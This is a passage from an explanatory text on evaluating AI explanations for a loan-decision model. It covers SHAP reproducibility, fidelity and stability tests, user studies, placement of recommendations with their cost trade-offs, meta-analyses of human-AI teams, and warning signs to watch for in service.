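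Recreating the explanation saves storage and can answer new questions, but it may not give the same reasons, because many explanation methods rely on random samples. Software can usually repeat its random choices if it starts from the same number, called a seed. However, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that the seed setting in a common version of SHAP doesn't control the sampling when it samples combinations of features instead of trying them all.

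The lender should therefore both store the explanation as displayed and keep what it needs to run the model again: the original record, the model, the transformations that prepare the inputs, and the reference data that supplies the baseline. All of these have to come from the same date.

Suppose that a year later the average income has risen from $40,000 to $42,000, and an engineer reruns the old model with the new average. This applicant's $35,000 becomes −0.7 instead of −0.5, the log-odds fall to −1.66, and the estimate is 16%. The engineer can see that this doesn't match the stored output of 18%.

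A change in the reference data is harder to spot. If the average risk score rises from 1 to 1.4, the risk score's contribution shrinks to −0.5 × (2 − 1.4) = −0.30, and income becomes the main reason at −0.40. The estimate is still 18%, and the contributions still add up to the difference between the new baseline and the output. Only a recorded version number for the reference data would reveal the mistake.

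Checking that the baseline and contributions add up to the model's output is still worthwhile. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran this check, and its tree models passed. For one type of neural network, however, separate runs meant to explain the same model implied outputs for the same person that differed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

After every update, the lender can rerun a fixed set of old files and compare the new reasons with the previous ones. If the main reason changes for many files, an engineer should be able to trace this to something in the update.

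### Fidelity: change the inputs and rerun the model

Once the explanations are running, the lender can test them, starting with a test that needs no participants. If an explanation lists the risk score as the main reason, changing the risk score should change the output more than changing anything else.

| Change to this applicant's record | Log-odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 18% |
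| Risk score from 2 to the average of 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Income from $35,000 to the average of $40,000 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Hill instead of Harbour | −1.1 | 25% |

The first two changes move the log-odds by 0.5 and 0.4, exactly as the contributions predict. The move to Hill raises them by 0.4, although the district's contribution was only −0.29. The explanation is still correct, because its baseline was the average mix of districts rather than Hill. A tester has to use the same baseline as the explanation, here by trying all three districts and weighting the results by population.

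For an opaque model, the lender could change the feature that the explanation lists first in each of 200 files, then repeat the test with a randomly chosen feature. If the estimate moves by an average of 8 percentage points in the first test and 7 in the second, the explanations are barely better than random choice at identifying influential features.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems with tests of this kind. The result can depend on how the tester changes the values and on the predicted class, and different versions of the test can disagree. Changing one value can also create an applicant who couldn't exist. A lender should try at least two ways of changing the values and report approvals and refusals separately. It should also trust the test more for the order of the reasons than for their exact size, since Shapley values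 split the effect of features that act together.

Alternatively, one can train a model on invented records that follow a known rule and check whether the explanation method finds that rule. However, the model may have learned a different way to get the same answers.

### Stability: repeat the calculation

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives a simple recipe for the next test. Keep the model and the applicant fixed, run the explanation five times, and compare all ten pairs of runs. Each run in the main experiments drew a new random sample of 100 people for comparison. These are the results for a neural network designed for tables, which was often among the least stable of the five model types:

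| Dataset | Pairs with a different main reason | People whose main reason changed at least once | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (198 people) | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes (79 people) | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit (9,000 people) | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

In the last dataset, rerunning the explanation could have changed the main reason given to two out of three people. The researchers also measured how much the contributions themselves changed, and that measure showed almost no problem. When two reasons are nearly equal, a tiny shift is enough to swap them. A lender that shows people a ranked list should therefore test the ranking.

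A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. The model gave one German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. Over five runs, four features made the top three three times each, another made it twice, and the number of existing credits made it once, ranking anywhere from second to eleventh. The researchers give an example of a rule that calls a reason stable if it makes the top three in at least four runs, and none of this applicant's reasons met it. This was an extreme case, as the typical applicant in that dataset had three stable reasons.

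The loan formula would have the same problem if the lender estimated the averages from a sample. Suppose risk scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to income. With a sample of 100 people, the contributions of −0.50 and −0.40 typically vary by about 0.05 and 0.08, so income would rank ahead in roughly one run in seven. With a sample of 1,600, this would almost never happen.

Larger samples helped in the experiments too. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 people cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. That share is still high for a letter explaining why someone was refused a loan, and the larger sample takes more computing.

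Some methods make the reasons repeat with less computation, but the repeated reasons can still be unrepresentative. The lender could save one random sample and always use it, though the reasons would still depend on who happened to be in it. Summarising the training data as 100 typical points greatly reduced the variation between runs. But with a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting explanations had a different top three from a calculation that used all the training data, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

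*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines stability differently, as giving consistent explanations for similar cases. This is also worth testing, for example by raising the applicant's income by $100 and checking whether the main reason given changes. If it does, the model may really treat the two incomes differently, in which case a more consistent explanation would be less faithful.

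### Whether people can answer their own question

An explanation that passes both tests can still mislead its reader, as the credit card study by Xuan and colleagues showed. The lender should check whether each recipient can answer the question it wrote down for them.

An applicant could read the explanation and then say whether correcting the risk score to 1 would get them the loan (the correct answer is no). An officer could look for the mistake in a file where someone has typed an income of $53,000 as $35,000. Both should also get a question that the explanation can't answer, to test whether they notice.

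Researchers more often ask people to predict what the AI will decide. Baer and colleagues did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes. The explanation highlighted the part of the chart that the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

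People predicted less accurately at 70% fidelity than at 100%, but lowering it to 55% made no further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Readers may therefore not notice small gains in fidelity, although the lender still owes an applicant correct reasons. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Others predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so testers should ask for the reason as well as the prediction.

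### Satisfaction and simplified tasks

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing its effects, but *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows that it can miss some of them. In the study, 189 people chose the best ages for claiming US Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and the third got none. Everyone then took a test without help.

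Useful explanations led to significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than no explanation, but the difference in average error fell just short of significance. People given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, but the two groups reported similar satisfaction. Similarly, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which people's sense that a system was explainable was closely related to their trust in it but only modestly related to their accuracy.

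Simplified tasks can also mislead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues used photographs of meals and an AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the realistic task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations.

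| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it in the simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred it in the realistic task | 37% | 63% |
| Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the simplified task would have found no difference in accuracy. If the designer had instead asked people which explanation they preferred after the realistic task, the ingredient list would have won, even though it made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. When 11 people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, however, eight preferred the similar meals. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so a lender shouldn't rely only on tests in which loan officers think aloud.

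Realistic tests take a lot of experts' time. A project described on AIhub tested LIME, SHAP and another popular explanation method with fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their normal work. None of the methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the baseline.

Before running such a trial, the lender can check whether the explanation contains anything the officer could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this check on two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the reanalysis suggests this was because the explanations offered almost no useful information that people didn't already have.

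### Comparing decisions under two placements

The last test is the only one that directly measures what the lender wants to know. Suppose it takes 200 yes/no cases with known answers, and the AI's recommendation is right in 160 of them. Under placement A, officers see the recommendation and its reasons when they open the file. Under placement B, they see the same screen after a provisional decision. The figures are invented:

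| | Placement A | Placement B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the AI was right (160) | 144 (90%) | 132 (82.5%) |
| Accepted when the AI was wrong (40) | 28 (70%) | 16 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 144 + 12 = 156 | 132 + 24 = 156 |

In a yes/no case, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, which is where the 12 and the 24 come from. With either placement, 78% of decisions are correct, slightly below the 80% the AI would get alone. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the placement doesn't matter.

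The mistakes are different, though. Officers under A accepted 28 wrong recommendations and rejected 16 right ones, while officers under B did the reverse. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs a and rejecting a right one costs r, then:

cost of A − cost of B = (28a + 16r) − (16a + 28r) = 12 × (a − r)

B is better whenever accepting bad advice costs more than rejecting good advice. In lending, that depends on what the AI recommended. Suppose a loan that defaults costs the lender $5,000, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it $1,000 in lost profit:

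| | If all 200 recommendations were to approve | If all 200 were to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Placement A | $156,000 | $108,000 |
| Placement B | $108,000 | $156,000 |
| Always following the AI | $200,000 | $40,000 |

For approvals, always following the AI gives the most correct decisions but costs the most, because all 40 of its mistakes are bad loans. For refusals, always following it costs the lender by far the least, though the 40 people it would wrongly turn away might value those mistakes at much more than $1,000 each.

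A lender can't use A for refusals and B for approvals, because officers would soon learn that a missing recommendation meant "approve". The lender has to choose one placement for the actual mix of cases, so it should count approvals and refusals separately and add up the costs.

The lender should randomly assign each officer to only one placement, because what officers learn under one would carry over to the other. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers who study models' internals to compare their methods with standard alternatives. The equivalent here is a third group of officers who see the recommendation without reasons.

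With 200 separate decisions under each placement, the gap between 70% and 40% would be hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between 90% and 82.5% would be borderline. Decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so twenty officers with ten files each would be better than two with a hundred each. The test will also provide less evidence about applicants like this one, because few of them have a known outcome.

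### Meta-analyses of joint performance

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, as they did under both placements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better. The team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

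People gained more from AI in studies where it gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain, because those studies may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) offers a better test because it compares people who saw AI advice with and without an explanation. It covers 33 studies of classification tasks, and 7,706 people took part in this comparison. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of the people without one, where 50% would mean no effect.

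Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. Haag found no clear difference between feature contributions, examples and counterfactuals. People given advice and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

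These results are a good reason not to assume that explanations will make officers more accurate. But Haag measured only the share of correct decisions, and placements A and B are identical on that measure. Explanations could change which mistakes people make even if their average effect on accuracy is close to zero.

### Warning signs in service

Explanations that pass every test before launch can still go wrong later. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for changes in explanation quality, along with records of how people use explanations and when an explanation may have misled someone. For the lender, the signs might include:

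| Sign | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A reason contradicts the record, such as "low income" beside a payslip for $60,000 | Whether the explanation is out of date, or the software used the wrong transformation |
| The baseline and contributions don't add up to the output | Whether the model and the explanation come from different versions |
| The main reason changes when an officer reloads the page | The size of the comparison sample |
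| "District" goes from the main reason in 5% of refusals to 15% in a month | Whether the applicants, the model or the reference data changed |
| Hardly anyone opens the explanations | Whether officers open them when they disagree with the formula |
| Officers accept wrong advice as often as right advice | Whether they look at the original documents before deciding |

Software can catch the first four signs by comparing stored numbers. When it finds one, the lender should stop showing the affected explanations until an engineer has found the cause. The last two signs need more interpretation.

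An officer may have good reason to leave an explanation unopened in an easy case. It is more worrying if officers also skip explanations before overruling the formula or accepting an estimate that rests on an obvious error in the file. Moving the main reason onto the first screen might help, but the lender should test that change like any other. More views wouldn't show that decisions had improved.

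Acceptance of wrong advice is the most important sign and the hardest to measure, because repayment results arrive late and only for approved loans. The lender can measure it sooner with practice files that contain planted errors, like those used to test source links. Suppose officers get 20 of these files a month, and in ten of them the error makes the recommendation wrong. If officers accept nine of the ten sound recommendations and nine of the ten faulty ones, the explanations aren't helping them tell the two apart, however often officers open the explanations. One officer's results on ten files could easily be luck, so the lender should combine all its officers' results before changing the screen.
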